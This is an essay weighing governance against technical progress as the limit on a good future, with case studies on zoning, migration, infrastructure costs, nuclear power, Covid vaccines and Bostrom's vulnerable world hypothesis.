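# Governance and technical progress: which limits a good future more?

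## What the claim says, and what would make governance the bottleneck

Most writers who ask what a good future depends on emphasize either science and technology or government. The first group looks to advances such as better medicines, cheaper energy and machines that take over more of the work. The second looks to the laws, offices, courts and elections through which a society runs its common affairs. Many in the second group go further and argue that people already have, or will soon have, most of the technology a good future needs, and that bad government is what prevents that future. In economic terms, they think governance is the *bottleneck*, the input that would raise the result most if it were improved and the others stayed the same.

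Some writers disagree with the claim and credit technology with most of the improvement in human life so far, under both good and bad governments. Others think nobody yet knows how to solve the problems that governments fail at, so better government would change less than people hope. The dispute is partly about political economy, the study of how politics and economic life shape each other, and partly about ethics, because what limits a good future depends on what makes a future good.

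### The terms

*Governance* is the way a society makes, carries out and corrects its collective decisions, above all through its government. The World Bank, which scores more than 200 economies on governance every year, defines it about as broadly. Its definition, given in *The Worldwide Governance Indicators* (Jiang, Jain and colleagues, 2025), includes how citizens choose, watch and replace their governments, how well a government forms and carries out policy, and how far citizens and the state respect the rules that govern their dealings. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama (2013), in *What Is Governance?*, defines it more narrowly as a government's ability to make and enforce rules and to deliver services, whether or not it is democratic. He leaves out democracy because development agencies commonly believe that democracy and good government support each other, and nobody can test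 that belief if the definition of one already contains the other.

The broad sense of governance better suits the question of a good future, because a society that carries out its decisions well but cannot correct them is in trouble. Fukuyama's distinction still matters, because skill in governing can serve bad aims. He borrows an example from the political scientist Bo Rothstein: it is far from clear that a state with ruthlessly efficient concentration camp guards is better governed than one whose guards take bribes.

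*Institutions* are the lasting rules that shape what people and officials gain or lose by acting. The standard definition, from the economic historian Douglass North's *Institutions* (1991), includes formal rules such as constitutions, laws and property rights, and informal ones such as customs, taboos and codes of conduct. In *Institutions, Technology and Prosperity* (2025), the economist Daron Acemoglu adds that how people interpret and enforce a law is part of the institution. Two identically worded bans on bribery are therefore different institutions if only one is enforced. Governance is what people do under such rules, and sometimes to change them.

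State capacity is a government's ability to carry out what it has decided. *Beyond State Capacity* (Williams, 2020) warns that the term describes what a state could do, which would match what it actually does only if the bureaucracy were a single agent following clear orders as well as it could. Real bureaucracies consist of many people with their own preferences and partial information, and they answer to several political masters who disagree. *State capacity* (Honig, Khan and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to include the ability to adapt and learn over time, and argues that technical fixes will not build capacity unless they fit politicians' incentives. So a country can train its officials well and still see little change in what its government does.

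*Technical progress* is growth in what people know how to do with nature, machines, medicine and software. *Know-how* is broader and means practical knowledge of how to get any kind of result, whether in a laboratory or a tax office.

### What a good future may mean

Most people who argue about governance and technology take a better future to mean something like greater *welfare*, or people's lives going better. Economists usually begin with income. By Acemoglu's figures, average income per head in the 12 richest countries is about 63 times that in the 11 poorest. He calls income a very rough measure of prosperity, though gaps this large go along with large differences in poverty and life expectancy.

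A high average can hide extreme inequality. Acemoglu points to colonial Barbados, where English planters had completely secure rights to their plantations and the people they had enslaved, while most of the population had no right even to their own labor. A good future presumably needs a fair distribution as well as a high total. It also depends on avoiding a catastrophe that ends civilization, which would cancel every other gain. Finally, many people in slaveholding societies saw nothing wrong with slavery, and people today may have moral blind spots too. If so, a rich, safe and reasonably equal society could still be doing something badly wrong, and it would need the freedom to discover this and correct it.

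Being well governed may also be good in itself. Fukuyama imagines a police state that controls street crime through mass arrests and torture. Someone who would rather accept more crime than live there cares about how a state governs as well as its results.

The choice among these ends favors one answer before anyone looks at evidence. Cheap medicine can raise life expectancy even under a bad government, but it is hard to see how any invention alone could give people a fair trial. And if good governance is part of a good future, the claim that governance limits the future is partly true by definition. The open question is how far governance limits the other goods.

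### Where the idea comes from

In 1922 the American sociologist William Ogburn gave the name *cultural lag* to the idea that institutions trail behind technology. Machines and materials change first, the laws and customs adapted to them change later, and people live through a period of maladjustment in between. His main example was industrial accidents. He estimated that American industry was injuring enough workers to need a compensation system by some point between 1850 and 1870, but most industrial states didn't have one until about 1915. In the meantime an injured worker had to sue, under a common law that could excuse the employer if a fellow worker had caused the accident. Ogburn's hypothesis stayed popular into the 1950s, as *Theoretical inertia in American sociology* recounts, although critics attacked it as subjective. The accident example illustrates their objection, since the length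 of the lag depends on a judgment about when the law *should* have changed.

The political scientist Thomas Homer-Dixon recast the idea as a matter of supply and demand. *The Ingenuity Gap* (Homer-Dixon 1995), and a book of the same name in 2000, defined ingenuity as ideas that people apply to practical problems. Technical ingenuity produces things such as crops that grow in eroded soil. *Ingenuity Theory*, his address to the Royal Society of London, lists court systems, markets and parliamentary democracies as products of social ingenuity. A gap opens when a society needs more ingenuity to maintain its standard of living than it supplies. Homer-Dixon thinks the need is rising fast because the systems people depend on have become more complex, more connected and faster. He admitted in 1995 that he had no precise measure of ingenuity, and nobody has yet measured the gap, so it remains a way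 of thinking about the problem.

The most quotable version comes from the biologist Edward O. Wilson. In a public conversation with James Watson at Harvard in September 2009, covered in Harvard Magazine's *James Watson and Edward O. Wilson*, he described the real problem of humanity as "paleolithic emotions; medieval institutions; and god-like technology". He offered no argument for the remark. People who repeat it in favor of institutional reform also tend to overlook the emotions, which such reform would not bring up to date.

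### Waste, delay and danger

The complaint that governance has fallen behind covers three different claims, and evidence for one may not support the other two.

Bad governance may waste technology that people already have. A point that Homer-Dixon takes from the economist Paul Romer supports this claim. A design or a chemical formula is *nonrival*, meaning that one person's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else, and it costs very little to copy. If anyone can copy the method for making water safe, then a city without safe water must lack something else. Competent government is an obvious candidate, as is money. Jiang and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Rajkumar and Swaroop in which public spending on health reduced child mortality only in countries with strong governance, while extra spending often did little where governance was weak.

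Bad governance may also delay technology that does not yet exist. Homer-Dixon calls social ingenuity a precursor to technical ingenuity, because inventors depend on markets, funding agencies, universities and a government that works. The Carnegie Endowment (2000), in a summary of an event on the subject, explains that firms pay for research in the hope of profit, so they need markets with enforced property rights. On this account, a country gets new technology partly by improving its institutions, so it cannot really choose between governance and technology.

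The remaining claim is that bad governance makes powerful technology dangerous. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, argues that deeper understanding of the world gives individuals and small groups more power both to improve it and to damage it. He quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that the danger of technology is intrinsic because useful and harmful techniques lie too close together to separate. Von Neumann expected no cure-all, and what hope he had rested on a long series of small, correct decisions. The fear is that present institutions will not make those decisions well or quickly enough.

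These claims lead to different advice. Someone worried about waste or delay can support faster research, even while expecting it to disappoint, but someone worried about danger may want some research to slow down until governments catch up.

### How to tell whether something is a bottleneck

A small calculation makes the idea exact. Suppose that the value *V* of a future depends on two inputs, technology *T* and governance *G*, and that someone could give each a score. One simple rule for combining them is the harmonic mean:

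V = 2TG / (T + G)

The harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of the two numbers. A society whose technology is much better than its governance, with T = 4 and G = 1, has a value of 1.6. Doubling technology raises the value to about 1.78, a gain of 11 percent, while doubling governance raises it to about 2.67, a gain of 67 percent. Governance is a severe bottleneck here. If G stays at 1, the value stays below 2 however high T goes, so better technology alone would always add less than 25 percent.

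Much of this result comes from the rule, however, and other rules are just as easy to write down.

| Rule for combining T and G | Value at T = 4, G = 1 | After doubling T | After doubling G |
|---|---|---|---|
| The smaller of the two | 1 | 1 (no change) | 2 (+100%) |
| Harmonic mean | 1.6 | 1.78 (+11%) | 2.67 (+67%) |
| Square root of T × G | 2 | 2.83 (+41%) | 2.83 (+41%) |
| Ordinary average | 2.5 | 4.5 (+80%) | 3 (+20%) |

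The rows differ in how well one input can substitute for the other. In the top row it can't substitute at all, so extra technology is useless to a badly governed society. In the bottom row the two inputs substitute freely, so doubling the more plentiful one adds more. With the square root, doubling either input adds 41 percent whatever the starting scores, so there is no bottleneck.

*T* and *G* are still *complements* in the square root case, meaning that each is worth more when there is more of the other. People who argue that governance is the bottleneck often show only that technology does more good in well-run countries. That finding is consistent with both the square root and the harmonic mean. To establish a bottleneck, they would also have to show that technology cannot easily make up for bad government.

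No one has real scores to put into these formulas, and it is not obvious what doubling governance would mean. The World Bank's team chooses not to merge its six governance scores, such as rule of law and control of corruption, into a single number for each country because it thinks the result would be too broad to interpret. The formulas are useful for working out what the claim requires, but they can't be used to test whether it is true.

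All four rules also assume that more technology never does harm. Suppose, under the harmonic mean, that doubling technology from 4 to 8 with governance unchanged also creates a one-in-ten chance of a catastrophe that reduces the value to zero. The expected value is then nine-tenths of 1.78, or 1.6, the same as before the doubling. If the chance is any higher, the society would do better to keep technology at 4.

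Even if governance is the bottleneck, it may be the wrong place to put effort, because the definition ignores cost. Suppose that doubling governance costs ten times as much as doubling technology. One unit of money spent on technology then gives an 11 percent gain, while ten units spent on governance give 67 percent, or less than 7 percent per unit. Technology gives the larger gain per unit whenever the cost ratio is above six to one, so a donor or researcher with only a little to spend does better by funding technology. Someone with ten units does better by funding governance, because ten doublings of technology would leave the value just short of 2, a gain of under 25 percent.

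The bottleneck also moves as the inputs change. If governance in the example rose from 1 to 4, it would equal technology, and any further rise would make technology the scarcer input. Nielsen expects something similar within science, where machines far more intelligent than people would remove many of the present obstacles to research, but even then new ones would appear.

### A thought experiment, and where people part

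"Governance" covers both the people who govern and the rules they govern under. A thought experiment can separate the two. In it, people as able as the best officials now serving fill every government post overnight, from the cabinet to the permit office. They also want what the public would want if it were informed. Political economists call such officials *congruent*. Everything else stays the same, including the election calendar, the party donors, the lobbies, the promotion rules and what voters know. How much closer to a good future would this government bring its country?

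Anyone who answers "a great deal closer" is blaming *selection*, the processes that decide who holds office. Those who answer "not much" usually blame *incentives*, the rewards and penalties officials face for each choice. Homer-Dixon leans at least partly toward this second view. In Penguin Random House's *Author Q&A* about his book, he guesses that today's leaders are as smart and well-motivated as those of any earlier period, and that they look worse because their problems are harder and organized interests block every bold proposal. He offers this as an impression, without data. Economists of the *public choice* school, who model officials and voters as responding to incentives like anyone else, would also expect the new officials to disappoint. Their critics give more weight to character and skill.

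A disagreement about history underlies this one. Acemoglu and many other economists hold that institutions cause prosperity, partly by shaping innovation and the use of technology. If countries instead grow rich first and acquire good government afterwards, the case for governance as the bottleneck loses much of its support. People who credit technology with most human progress can accept that institutions matter somewhat, but they doubt that the world looks like the upper rows of the table.

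Others think that both sides overlook ignorance. Homer-Dixon divides the supply of ingenuity into two stages, thinking of a solution and then delivering it. Complaints about governance mostly concern delivery, but some problems may never have had a workable solution to deliver. The economist Richard Nelson asked why a country that could land people on the moon could not mend its ghettos, and the problems behind his question may be an example. If so, even honest officials with excellent incentives could not have solved them.

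Someone could also accept that governance is the bottleneck and still fund laboratories, because they think nobody knows how to improve governments deliberately, or that doing so costs far more than six times as much as improving technology. The answer may also depend on how fast technology advances. Under the harmonic mean, once technology has gone from 4 to 8, doubling governance raises the result by 80 percent instead of 67, so the faster technology advances relative to governance, the more governance limits the result. That assumes governance doesn't change in the meantime, but new technology, including AI, may also change how people govern.

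## The case that bad governance wastes technology we already have

If bad governance wastes existing technology, large gains should be available without any new invention. Builders know how to build apartment blocks and subways, airlines can carry a worker from a poor country to a rich one within a day, and engineers have run nuclear power plants since the 1950s. In each case, rules or official decisions limit how much people use these technologies. Economists' estimates of some of these losses range from almost nothing to more than the world's current output.

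### Housing in productive cities

Americans in New York or San Francisco earn more than similar workers in most other cities, largely because firms there are more productive. Steel frames and elevators, both more than a century old, would let many more people live in those places. But zoning and other land-use rules limit the height and number of buildings, so when local firms do well, rents and house prices rise while the number of workers changes little.

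The best-known estimate of the loss comes from Hsieh and Moretti's *Housing Constraints and Spatial Misallocation* (2019). In their model, workers choose among 220 metropolitan areas by comparing wages, housing costs and how pleasant each place is. Hsieh and Moretti estimate that if New York, San Francisco and San Jose had had the land-use rules of the median American city between 1964 and 2009, US output in 2009 would have been 3.7 percent higher, or 8.9 percent higher assuming nobody had any personal attachment to a particular city.

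In 2021 the economist Bryan Caplan found some large miscalculations in these figures, and Hsieh and Moretti confirmed the mistakes. Bet On It's *Hsieh-Moretti on Housing Regulation* recounts the correction. In the case where they had reported 8.9 percent, annual growth rises from 0.795 to 1.49 percent, which compounds to a gain of about 36 percent over 45 years. So at first the loss looked much bigger than they had reported.

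Then Greaney (2026), in a comment on *Housing Constraints and Spatial Misallocation*, reran the original code and found errors. With those fixed, the same reform *lowered* output. He also found that counting workers in thousands instead of one by one would change the estimated effect on GDP, which makes no sense. When he changed the model to fix this, the reform raised output again, but by about a hundredth of what Hsieh and Moretti had reported. His early draft put the gain at 0.02 percent, according to Market Urbanism's *An Autopsy of Hsieh & Moretti (2019)?* (2023).

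Hsieh rejects the criticism. According to Market Urbanism's summary, he argues that Greaney ignores economy-wide adjustments that make the unit of population irrelevant, but this does not address the coding errors. As a rough check on the size of the effect, Bet On It's *Hsieh Replies to Greaney* also calculates that if 5 percent of Americans moved to places where they would earn 5 percent more, output would rise by 0.25 percent. That is more than ten times Greaney's early figure but still far below 3.7 percent.

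The gain can be so small because the original model assumes that each extra worker in a city adds a little less than the one before. New arrivals then push wages down in New York and up in the towns they left, which cancels most of the benefit. Duranton and Puga (2023), in *Urban Growth and Its Aggregate Implications*, think this assumption misses the reason for having big cities. In their model, people learn more and become more productive in larger cities, although longer commutes and more expensive housing offset part of the benefit. When they simulate seven large, restrictive American cities issuing building permits as freely as a city at the 75th percentile, those cities gain about 18 million residents. Output per person rises by 7.95 percent and consumption by 2.16 percent.

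Consumption is the better guide to how well people live. American output per person grew by about 2.1 percent a year from 1950 to 2010, so a 2.16 percent gain is roughly one ordinary year of growth, and it happens only once. The estimate may also be too high, since the model leaves out the tendency of skilled people to gather in certain cities. In his Market Urbanism piece, Salim Furth doubts that the next 20 million New Yorkers would include as many investment bankers willing to work 70-hour weeks. But cities also restrict commercial property, and *The Impact of Commercial Real Estate Regulations on U.S. Output* (Babalievsky, Herkenhoff and colleagues, 2023) estimates that moderately loosening those rules across all American cities would raise output by about 3 to 6 percent.

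All of these estimates come from models, and other economists doubt that regulation explains housing costs. *Supply Constraints Do Not Explain House Price and Quantity Growth* (Louie, Mondragon and Wieland, 2025) compared American metropolitan areas from 2000 to 2020. If strict rules limit building, rising incomes should mostly raise prices in strict areas and mostly lead to new homes in lenient ones. The paper found no such difference. House prices rose by about 2.4 percent a year after inflation in San Francisco and 1 percent in Houston, in both cases slightly faster than incomes per head, which rose by 2.2 percent in San Francisco and 0.83 percent in Houston.

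This challenge is serious, but it has limits. In replying to critics, Louie and colleagues accept that building more homes lowers prices and that rules can matter within particular neighborhoods. Their method also depends on differences between metropolitan areas, so it would miss a restriction that had spread to nearly all of them, and something like that may have happened. Glaeser and Gyourko (2025), in *America's Housing Supply Problem*, show that building has slowed sharply even in Atlanta, Dallas, Miami and Phoenix, which used to build freely, and that housing growth rates across areas have converged at a low level. If the national housing stock had grown after 2000 as fast as in the previous two decades, the country would have 15 million more homes. They consider land-use regulation the most natural explanation but say they have not proved it.

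The estimated gains from an actual reform are smaller than those in most of the models. São Paulo changed how much developers could build along its transport corridors. Marginal Revolution's *Estimating the Economic Value of Zoning Reform* (2026) reports on a study which found that developers then filed to build more apartments in the affected blocks. The study estimates that the reform increases the city's housing stock by 1.6 percent, lowers prices by 0.4 percent and produces gains worth 0.65 percent of the city's GDP. That is a good return on changing a rule, though the fall in prices is too small to notice.

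### Barriers to migration

By far the largest estimated losses come from barriers that stop people moving between countries. A worker who leaves a poor country for a rich one usually earns several times as much, often for similar work, because of the capital, firms and institutions there. To move, the worker needs only a plane ticket and a visa, but the visa is hard to get. In fiscal year 2010, 13.6 million people applied for the 50,000 places in the US visa lottery, or 272 for each place.

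*Economics and Emigration* (Clemens 2011) reviews the few estimates of how much output the world loses by limiting migration between countries. The models behind these estimates treat labor much as Hsieh and Moretti do. They start with the gap between what a worker produces in poor and rich countries, assume people move until the gap closes, and add up the extra output. Open Borders, a site that campaigns for free migration, lists the estimated gains as 67 to 147 percent of world GDP. Clemens points out that this is ten to a hundred times the estimated gain from removing the remaining barriers to trade and capital.

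The exact percentages are unreliable because they assume that an enormous share of the people in poor countries has moved, which is far outside anything economists have observed. Clemens's result for smaller changes is more useful. He calculates that the world would gain more from the emigration of less than 5 percent of the population of poor regions than from abolishing all policy barriers to trade in goods and the movement of capital.

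The economist George Borjas made the main objection in 2015. The models assume that rich countries stay as productive as they are now, however many people arrive. But if migrants bring with them some of the habits and political loyalties that keep their home countries poor, mass migration could damage the institutions that made moving worthwhile. Borjas showed that under some assumptions the gain disappears or becomes a loss. Clemens and Lant Pritchett answered in 2019 with a model that includes this effect. They found that it could justify some limits on migration, but their evidence suggested these should be looser than the limits in force. Nobody has seen the kind of migration that would settle the matter. Borjas's objection is much weaker for moderate increases, and even a tiny fraction of Clemens's figure is larger than most of the housing estimates.

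### Roads and subways

Losses are easier to see in infrastructure than in a model of the whole economy, because we can compare what governments pay now with what they or other governments have paid for much the same thing. The Interstate highways are a convenient case because the United States built them over several decades to fairly uniform standards. Brooks and Liscow (2023), in *Infrastructure Costs*, found that spending per new mile more than tripled after inflation between the 1960s and the 1980s. The states were using more labor and materials on each mile. Wages and the price of materials don't explain the increase, and neither does harder terrain, at least as far as Brooks and Liscow could measure it.

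Later Interstates cost more partly because they had more bridges and ramps and took more winding routes, as Brooks and Liscow show in a 2019 draft. Rising incomes and house prices account statistically for about half of the increase in cost. Brooks and Liscow also suspect "citizen voice", the tools Americans gained around 1970 to influence or delay public works, such as environmental reviews, mandatory hearings and lawsuits. After 1970 the link between a state's income and its cost per mile became five times stronger, as one would expect if richer residents were using those tools. They call this evidence suggestive, which seems right, because much else changed in the United States around then.

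Subways show a much larger gap. In the Transit Costs Project's *Understanding Transit Infrastructure Costs in American Cities*, which draws on more than 900 projects in 59 countries, the United States has the sixth-highest average cost per kilometer. The five countries above it put far more of their track in tunnels, which are expensive. New York's East Side Access rail project took 24 years and $11.2 billion, and became the most expensive transit project per mile ever built (Institute for Progress, 2026).

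The project's researchers think New York could cut its costs to about a tenth and match Italy. They get there by multiplying several causes:

| Cause of New York's extra cost | Multiplies the cost by |
|---|---|
| Labor | 1.5 |
| Procurement, and paying contractors to bear risk | 2 |
| Design and other soft costs | 1.2 to 1.3 |
| Overbuilding, especially of stations | 2.5 to 3 |

Together these causes multiply the cost by between 9 and 12. The researchers admit that the causes overlap and that differences in accounting make precise comparison difficult. Still, even if the true figure is half their estimate, New York could have several subway lines for the price of one. Stockholm, Istanbul and Milan use the same machines and also face difficult ground and buried ruins.

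The wider benefits of cheaper subways are more doubtful. The Transit Costs Project suggests that the ability to build dense urban transit would raise national output by about 10 percent, but that estimate relies on a 2015 draft of Hsieh and Moretti's paper, and the problems that Greaney found apply to it too. The finding that New York overpays for subways does not depend on this estimate.

### Nuclear power

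American utilities built dozens of reactors in the 1960s and 1970s, so the country had the technology. They then stopped ordering reactors as costs rose steeply, especially after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. In *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?*, Liu, He and colleagues (2025) blame the rise on stricter regulation, along with a lack of standard designs and rising prices for labor and materials. They find that in China the cost of building a plant has halved since 2000, and they credit standard reactor designs and a deliberate, staged effort to develop domestic suppliers.

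New safety rules explain some of the excess cost of building American nuclear plants but far from all of it, according to a study of 50 years of construction data that MIT's *Study identifies reasons for soaring nuclear plant cost overruns in the U.S* summarizes. The researchers attributed over half of the rise between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" costs such as supervising labor. They also found that later plants of an existing design cost more than the first one, though practice should have made them cheaper. People who want to build more reactors tend to blame the regulators, but these findings seem to point more to bad management of large projects than to too many rules. Changing the rules during construction can cause bad management too, though.

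The world's loss is also much harder to estimate. Liu and colleagues measure the cost of plants, but not the value of those that nobody built. Estimating that value requires guessing how many reactors a cheaper industry would have sold, how much coal they would have replaced, and how many people would have lived longer with cleaner air. The loss is probably large, because coal smoke kills many people every year.

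### Covid vaccines

New technology arrived fastest in the case of the Covid-19 vaccines. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and researchers at Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled on a vaccine design within days. The first volunteer received a dose in March. The US Food and Drug Administration authorized Moderna's vaccine on December 18, eleven months after it was designed.

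Nobody knew in January that the vaccine would work, so the eleven months were not all lost to bureaucracy. Most of the time went to trials, and the final trials had to wait until enough people had caught the virus in daily life. Some researchers proposed *challenge trials*, in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers who have received the vaccine. These might have given an answer months earlier, though factories would still have needed time to make the doses. The paperwork for the first American authorization, of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, took about three weeks, while thousands of Americans were dying of Covid every day. Regulators tend to get more blame for approving a bad product than for delaying a good one.

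Governments also failed to get Covid-19 vaccines to poor countries. Rich countries ordered far more doses in advance than they needed, India held back exports during its own outbreak, and at the end of 2021 fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. In 2022, Oliver Watson and colleagues at Imperial College London fitted a model of the epidemic to recorded and excess deaths in 185 countries, then ran it again without vaccines. They estimated that vaccines prevented 19.8 million deaths in the first year, and that about 600,000 more people would have lived if every country had met the World Health Organization's target of vaccinating 40 percent of its population by the end of 2021.

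Both numbers depend on assumptions about how people would have behaved without vaccines, and other researchers get much lower ones. John Ioannidis and colleagues estimated in 2025 that vaccines saved about 2.5 million lives worldwide from 2020 to 2024, because they assumed a less deadly virus and weaker protection. Either way, the vaccine rollout is weaker evidence of waste than people often suppose. In Watson's figures, vaccines saved more than thirty times as many people under the governments the world had as a fairer distribution would have added. A more ambitious vaccination target would narrow the gap, but would have required more doses than the world could easily make that year.

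Good governance also contributed to the speed. Through Operation Warp Speed, the American government paid companies to manufacture vaccine doses before anyone knew whether they worked. Taxpayers would lose the money if a vaccine failed, so the companies had no reason to wait.

### Many can block and few can decide

Three books published in 2025 give the same explanation for most of these cases. In *Abundance*, the journalists Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson argue that Americans' own rules have made housing, energy and transport scarce. In the 1960s and 1970s, reformers passed laws to stop governments from bulldozing neighborhoods and poisoning rivers. Those laws let citizens delay projects or sue, and opponents now use them to stop apartment blocks, rail lines and solar farms. Klein and Thompson, who write as liberals, also complain that liberal governments attach too many goals to each project,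 so that an affordable housing program must also promote small contractors, local hiring and green building.

Marc Dunkelman's *Why Nothing Works* is a history of two impulses within American progressivism: to trust experts with enough central power to do big things, and to protect ordinary people from that power. The second became dominant after Robert Moses, a New York official, drove highways through the city's neighborhoods with little regard for the people who lived there. Dunkelman thinks it went too far, because while hardly anyone today can do what Moses did, nobody can weigh the competing objections and make a final decision either.

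Requiring many approvals can block most projects even when each body rarely refuses. Suppose a project needs the consent of ten bodies, and each approves nine projects out of ten. If they decide independently, only about 35 percent of projects get through. With twenty bodies, about 12 percent do. In practice, opponents often compromise instead of blocking a project, but compromises also cost money, which may explain some of the extra ramps and noise barriers on the Interstates.

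In *Breakneck*, Dan Wang calls the United States a lawyerly society, which is good at stopping things, and China an engineering state, which builds very quickly. His account of China includes the one-child policy and the Covid lockdowns, where officials treated the population as something to engineer and few people could stop them. So a country that removes the means of stopping projects builds more but also has more such disasters. Someone who worries mainly about waste will accept that trade more readily than someone who worries about danger.

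The evidence fits this diagnosis only in part. Highway costs rose at about the right time, but the Transit Costs Project concludes that American cities could build cheaply without large changes in the law. It puts more blame on agencies that have too few skilled staff and leave the planning to consultants, and on politicians who meddle in technical details but do not help when a utility company refuses to cooperate. In Sweden and Italy, politicians decide whether to build a line and then leave the engineers alone. The American problem is a shortage of capable people in charge, which abolishing every environmental lawsuit in New York would not fix. France's nuclear program also fits the diagnosis poorly. The national utility built reactors with strong state support and few effective opponents, and costs still rose as the designs grew larger and more complex.

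Critics on the left have a different complaint. The law professor Zephyr Teachout, reviewing *Abundance* in the Washington Monthly, found it unclear whether Klein and Thompson wanted a few sensible changes to zoning or a broader attack on regulation. She also thought they paid too little attention to the power of large companies. That second point is a fair criticism of the book's emphasis, since a dominant firm can create scarcity as a zoning board can, and profit from it, but it doesn't show that zoning boards are harmless.

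Two legal changes in the US offer a test of the theory that vetoes are the main obstacle to building. In May 2025 the Supreme Court told judges to defer more to federal agencies over what an environmental review must cover, and a month later California exempted most new housing within its cities from the state's review law. If the theory is right, building should pick up noticeably over the following years. If it doesn't, the cause is probably interest rates, construction costs or the skills of the agencies.

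### When the barrier is what voters want

Someone could accept every number so far and still deny that governments are failing. Homeowners who vote against an apartment block know what they are doing. They like their street and elect a council that protects it. On this view, the homes go unbuilt to preserve something people value, and economists call that a loss only because they didn't count the street's value to the people who live there.

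Higher spending on highways is sometimes justified. If richer Americans wanted quieter and better-looking highways and were willing to pay for them, then much of the extra spending that Brooks and Liscow found bought something people valued. Environmental review also made governments count damage to people living beside the road. Highways were cheap in the 1960s partly because governments had left those residents to bear it.

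One way to test the defense is to check whether a rule serves its stated purpose. The usual case for zoning is that it keeps noisy or dirty businesses away from homes. In *Zoning*, Ho, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) compared 34 American metropolitan areas with Taipei, where shops and homes mix freely. They inferred from the use of floor space how strongly each neighborhood's rules favored homes or businesses, and found that the rules only weakly matched what each neighborhood was suited to. Most American zoning separates homes from businesses without making much better use of the land. If voters simply like the separation, they should defend it as a preference.

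It also matters who pays. Federal money covered most of the cost of the Interstates, so when residents demanded a noise barrier, taxpayers elsewhere paid for most of it. The residents might not have wanted it at full price. Similarly, American cities choose subway projects partly to attract as much federal money as possible. These look like real failures of governance, because the people who decide do not pay the full cost.

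Housing limits have a similar structure, except that the people they harm live elsewhere. Duranton and Puga calculate that under their hypothetical reform, existing New Yorkers would lose 0.046 percent of their consumption, or $46 for someone who spends $100,000 a year. People who moved in from less productive places would gain 6.55 percent. On their figures, the total gain to New York's 7.5 million newcomers would be roughly thirty times the total loss to existing residents. But these would-be newcomers still live in places like Ohio or Mississippi, so they cannot vote in New York.

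So New York's government may be serving its voters well. A congruent official wants what an informed public would want, but a city council and a national legislature serve different publics. If governance includes the choice of who gets a say, the missing homes are partly a failure of governance, and moving housing decisions from the city to the state or nation is a possible remedy. If governance only means serving the existing electorate, the missing homes are not a failure of governance. The broader definition seems better to me in the housing case, because New York and Ohio already share a government that could weigh both sides. The losses to insiders are also small enough that newcomers could afford to compensate them, although real homeowners may fear a fall in the value of their house more than the model accounts for. In São Paulo, the reform moved much housing wealth from current owners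 to future ones.

Migration is a harder case because no government answers to both the voters of a rich country and the people who want to move there. To someone who counts everyone's welfare equally, border controls may look like the greatest waste in the world. But Clemens's world total doesn't show how existing citizens would fare, which matters to anyone who thinks a state should put its own citizens first. The economist Gary Becker proposed that governments sell the right to immigrate and give the money to existing citizens. If voters accepted, that would suggest the barrier had survived mainly because nobody had arranged such a deal, which better governance could fix. If they refused, they would be protecting something they value more than the money, and a government that served them well would keep the border closed.

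## The case that technology without better governance is dangerous

A dangerous invention could kill most people, which is a much greater harm than the wealth lost when an invention is wasted. So someone who cares little about rents and subways may still think that governance limits how good the future can be.

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that technology has given humanity the power to destroy itself, while humanity's wisdom has grown "only falteringly, if at all". He thinks people lack maturity, foresight and coordination, and the last two are largely matters of governance. Ord dates the danger from the atomic bomb. He told the Los Angeles Review of Books that the bomb raised the risks people pose to themselves above natural risks such as asteroids. He expects that within a few centuries people will either control these risks or lose their future.

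Ord puts the chance of an *existential catastrophe* in the next 100 years at one in six, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Precipice*. The term covers human extinction and any other permanent loss of humanity's prospects. In Wiblin, Koehler and Harris's *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (2020), he attributes more than half of this risk to AI and estimates the risk from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30 and from natural ones at 1 in 10,000. Nobody has the data to calculate such numbers, so they are one careful person's guesses. But his figure for engineered pandemics is more than 300 times his figure for natural ones, so engineered pandemics would still be the bigger threat even if he has greatly overestimated their risk.

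### Inventions that nobody can take back

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most inventions so far have been beneficial, and some have been harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People can't un-invent a technology, and Bostrom thinks they have avoided drawing a black ball by luck.

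He illustrates the luck with nuclear weapons. A bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. But nobody knew this when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. If a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass had been enough, the American government could have closed every physics department, but the expelled students would have wondered why, and some would have worked it out. It could also have confiscated glass and batteries, though probably only after a few cities had been destroyed. Hundreds of people somewhere would have been angry, greedy or deluded enough to use the bomb.

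Bostrom hypothesizes that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the *semi-anarchic default condition*. By devastation he means anything at least as bad as 15 percent of the world's population dying, or world output falling by more than half for over a decade. The default condition is roughly how the world works now. States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns. Nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital security is at stake. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

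So whether an invention is a black ball depends partly on how the world is governed when it is invented. Bostrom sorts the possible disasters into four types, and better governance would help with some more than others.

| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Easy nuclear weapons | Very effective policing |
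| 2a | Powerful states have strong reasons to use destructive weapons | A nuclear first strike that the enemy can't answer | Agreements that states can't break |
| 2b | Very many people each gain from a slightly harmful act | Much worse global warming | Rules that bind every country |
| 0 | Everyone overlooks a hidden risk | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | Better knowledge, or luck |

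In the Type 2b case, Bostrom thinks a private gain of less than 1 percent of a person's income might persuade half the world to take part.

Type 0 doesn't fit the case for governance, because even well-coordinated people would go ahead with the technology, wrongly believing the benefits to be worth the risk. Something like this happened on a smaller scale in 1954, when American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb in the Castle Bravo test. They expected 6 megatons and got 15, because they had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not add to the explosion. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, scientists had calculated that the explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, and fortunately they were right. A better government could have demanded more checking before Castle Bravo, but the scientists would still have lacked the physics they needed to predict its yield.

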